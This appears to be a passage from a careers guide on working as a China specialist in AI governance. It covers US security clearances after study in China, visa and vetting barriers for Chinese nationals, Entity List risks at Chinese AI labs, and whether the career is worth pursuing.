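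The US government's guidelines for security clearances, in force since 2017, don't bar anyone for having studied in China. Officials consider the applicant's whole life, including whether relatives, friends, employers or money abroad could expose the applicant to pressure or divide their loyalty. They also consider which country is involved and how close the contact is. A semester at an American university's centre in Shanghai is therefore a much smaller problem than a spouse with family in Beijing or three years working for a Chinese AI company.

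The US government has reason to be cautious. USCET reports that Chinese intelligence officers have approached American students in China and recruited a few of them. The best-known is Glenn Duffie Shriver, who studied in Shanghai, took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence and applied to join the CIA. In 2011 a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

It is hard to tell how often having lived in China hurts an ordinary student's chances of getting a security clearance. USCET found a "widespread perception" among students that time there would prevent them from getting one, and that agencies were struggling to recruit people who knew the country. Its report gives no examples of applicants refused for that reason, but agencies don't publish their refusals by cause, so examples would be hard to find even if the fear were justified. The Defense Department publishes anonymised rulings on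 contractors' appeals, but nobody seems to have sorted these by how long the applicant spent in China, and they leave out everyone who gave up before appealing.

Delays in granting security clearances are better documented. Applicants who have studied in China often expect a longer wait, and a graduate with rent to pay may take another job in the meantime. An agency can lose a good candidate this way without refusing a clearance.

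The obstacle doesn't stop everyone. Matthew Pottinger reported from Beijing for Reuters and the Wall Street Journal between 1998 and 2005, and later became deputy national security adviser. Dennis Wilder studied Mandarin in Hong Kong before he directed China policy at the National Security Council and held a senior post at the CIA. However, both went when US-China relations were much better, and we don't hear about people who were turned away. 80,000 Hours thinks that working for foreign media causes fewer difficulties than working for an organisation tied to the Chinese state.

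The 80,000 Hours guide points out that the Boren Awards, which train future federal employees, list China among the countries they prefer applicants to study in. This suggested that part of the government wanted recruits with experience of China. That evidence is weaker now that the awards are suspended on the mainland, and an American can no longer rely on a government scholarship as a sign that the government approves of the trip. USCET recommends that agencies state publicly that study in China doesn't disqualify anyone, and publish more detail on which activities cause concern. This would take little effort and would help students who now have to guess.

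### Chinese citizens in the West

Chinese graduate students in the United States are the obvious people to recruit as China specialists, but they face the most obstacles. They already know the language, which would take an American 88 weeks to learn, and they may have former classmates at Moonshot or the CAC. The United States had 254,458 Chinese students in 2025–26, including 114,043 graduate students, according to Childs.

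Chinese nationals can't normally get an American security clearance, though 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of jobs at the main think tanks to require one. Researchers with ties to China also face suspicion, and the law firm Nixon Peabody noticed a sharp increase in investigations of them in early 2025. American citizenship doesn't always protect people. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department charged several academics, including Gang Chen, a Chinese-born American engineer at MIT. Prosecutors dropped his case in January 2022. 80,000 Hours therefore advises Chinese nationals to think carefully before they become China analysts at American think tanks, though many of them would be very good at the work.

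Visas are another difficulty. Between May and August 2025, the United States issued 40,034 student visas to Chinese nationals, 34% fewer than in the same months of 2024, according to Caixin. In July 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule that would limit foreign students' stays to four years, less time than many doctorates take. A federal court blocked the rule in September, before it took effect, and the case continues.

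A proposal from October 2026 could do more damage. Foreign graduates usually begin their careers through Optional Practical Training, which lets them work in their field for a year, or up to three in science and engineering. The Chinese news site Ifeng reports that the Department of Homeland Security wants universities to pay $70,000 for each student's first application and $30,000 for an extension. The first fee is about a junior think tank analyst's annual salary, and few universities would pay it so that a political science graduate could join a nonprofit. Ifeng also reports a survey in which 95% of American universities said foreign students would probably look to other countries if the program ended.

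Since September 2020, Britain has required students from China and some other countries to pass security vetting before taking postgraduate courses in AI and other subjects with military uses. A Chinese student who chooses Oxford over Stanford avoids the American fee but may have to wait for clearance.

Chinese citizens who study abroad for more than six months may also be disqualified from certain public-sector jobs in China, such as police posts, according to 80,000 Hours. A Chinese researcher who trains in America may therefore be ineligible for US government work because of their nationality and for some Chinese government jobs because of their time abroad. The jobs still open to them include research on cooperation and work for organisations that connect the two countries, where employers often want a mix of nationalities.

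### Jobs inside China

In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreigners with backgrounds in science and technology. Applicants don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer, and the visa offers longer stays and more flexibility than earlier ones. The engineer in the comparison above could use it to look for a post in Shanghai, but the political scientist, who would benefit much more from being there, probably couldn't.

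Even with a visa, foreigners are unlikely to get jobs in China that involve sensitive government information, according to 80,000 Hours. It found no published rule that excludes them, but China's State Secrets Law creates serious legal risks for foreigners who handle such information. Jobs at university laboratories and private companies are more realistic, though a foreigner without good Chinese would miss much of what colleagues say to one another and would find it hard to reach a senior post.

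Zhipu, Huawei, SenseTime and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to send them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The list doesn't forbid Americans from working at Zhipu, but an engineer who brought controlled know-how from a previous employer could break the law. Working at a listed organisation could also make it harder to get a security clearance or join sensitive American projects later.

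The Beijing Academy is an awkward case because it is one of the Chinese institutions most active in international cooperation on AI safety. Someone who wanted to build links between Chinese and Western researchers could do useful work there and then find many American partners wary of them. 80,000 Hours didn't name Moonshot or DeepSeek among the listed organisations, but the Commerce Department often adds companies, so it is worth checking the current list before accepting an offer.

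Working on safety at a Chinese laboratory also raises an ethical question, because a researcher might persuade colleagues to test their models better or might only help the laboratory build stronger ones. 80,000 Hours advises people to join only teams whose leaders already care about the risks, since a junior employee can rarely change a leader's mind. The same choice arises at American companies, but a foreigner in Beijing has fewer friends to consult and could lose their visa.

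### Whether the career is worth choosing

One argument for this career is that few people do this work. If only about 100 people work on coordination between China and the West, one more adds 1% to the total, and a good one may cover a subject that nobody else does. The work is also very important if advanced AI is as dangerous as many researchers fear. 80,000 Hours points out that if a career in AI governance doesn't work out, knowledge of China is still useful for work on trade, pandemics or nuclear weapons.

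80,000 Hours says that most people who choose this path will probably achieve little. It thinks a specialist has a large effect only if they are in a position to influence an important decision, they have the judgment to improve it, AI brings major dangers or benefits, and coordination between the countries is possible but would not happen anyway.

If each of the four conditions had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 6% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the median result can be poor while the average is good. A person who accepts those odds may still be right to try, just as it can be right to fund 16 vaccine projects in the hope that one works.

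The comparison with vaccines is too favorable, because two of the four conditions concern the world rather than the individual, so they hold for every specialist or for none. Suppose a foundation trains 50 people given these odds. There is a 25% chance that AI matters enough and that coordination is possible, in which case about a dozen of them make a difference, and a 75% chance that none do. Training more people protects the foundation against bad luck in individual careers, but not against being wrong about how much AI matters or whether coordination with Beijing is possible. This is a reason to value the training's general usefulness, since someone who understands Chinese regulators can do worthwhile work even if AI turns out to be manageable.

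Specialists can also do harm. One person who contacts the wrong official or publishes a private remark can make Chinese institutions warier of everyone who comes later. 80,000 Hours advises people to consult others before acting alone, even when they feel sure. An analyst whose first job is at a think tank seen as hostile to China may find years later that Chinese experts won't talk to them. A compromise a specialist helps to arrange may also have uses they would dislike, since much of the technology serves surveillance as well as safety.

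The most practical objection is that there may not be enough paid posts. In 2026, USCET found government agencies short of people who know China, and *What is Beijing thinking?* (Seth, 2026) describes a "major gap" in American language skills. Yet *Fewer opportunities, less passion, no clue?* (Chen, 2026) lists a lack of career paths among the reasons the supply of specialists is shrinking. Shortages of both specialists and jobs can exist together because agencies want people who can get security clearance, many candidates assume they can't get it, and there aren't many jobs outside government. A risk-focused group may likewise struggle for a year to find one good China researcher and then have no money for another.

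None of this evidence is specific to AI. A count of vacancies and applicants for jobs that combine China and AI would settle the matter, but nobody seems to publish one. Graduates can test demand for their own skills before committing two years to learning Chinese by submitting a few applications for fellowships at GovAI and similar groups, or for study grants from Coefficient Giving.

A shortage of specialists may also help newcomers. If USCET is right about retirements, vacancies will increase just as the small group of students from the early 2020s reaches mid-career. Someone who starts learning Chinese now could be competent by 2029 and would face much less competition than someone who graduated in 2015. This depends on employers still wanting to replace the people who leave, and on relations with China not getting so bad that employers stop recruiting specialists.

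### Which step to take first

Some of these choices are hard to reverse, so the order matters. Spending a month in China is a low-commitment way for people to find out whether they like the place enough to spend years on it, though anyone set on intelligence work should first ask how the trip could affect their prospects. Technical study can come early or late because it doesn't rule out other options. People should take a job at a Chinese company on the Entity List only after deciding that they don't want an American security clearance.

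People who want both government work and first-hand knowledge of China have two partial solutions. They can learn the language in Taiwan, which has good programmes and causes fewer problems with a security clearance, but they will learn less about how the mainland works. Or they can join the government first and let it send them. Mark Lambert, a member of the trust's working group, did several tours in Beijing as a diplomat before he became the State Department's China coordinator. Time spent in China as a diplomat won't raise questions in Washington, but diplomats can't move around as freely as students, and many Chinese people will be careful what they say to them.
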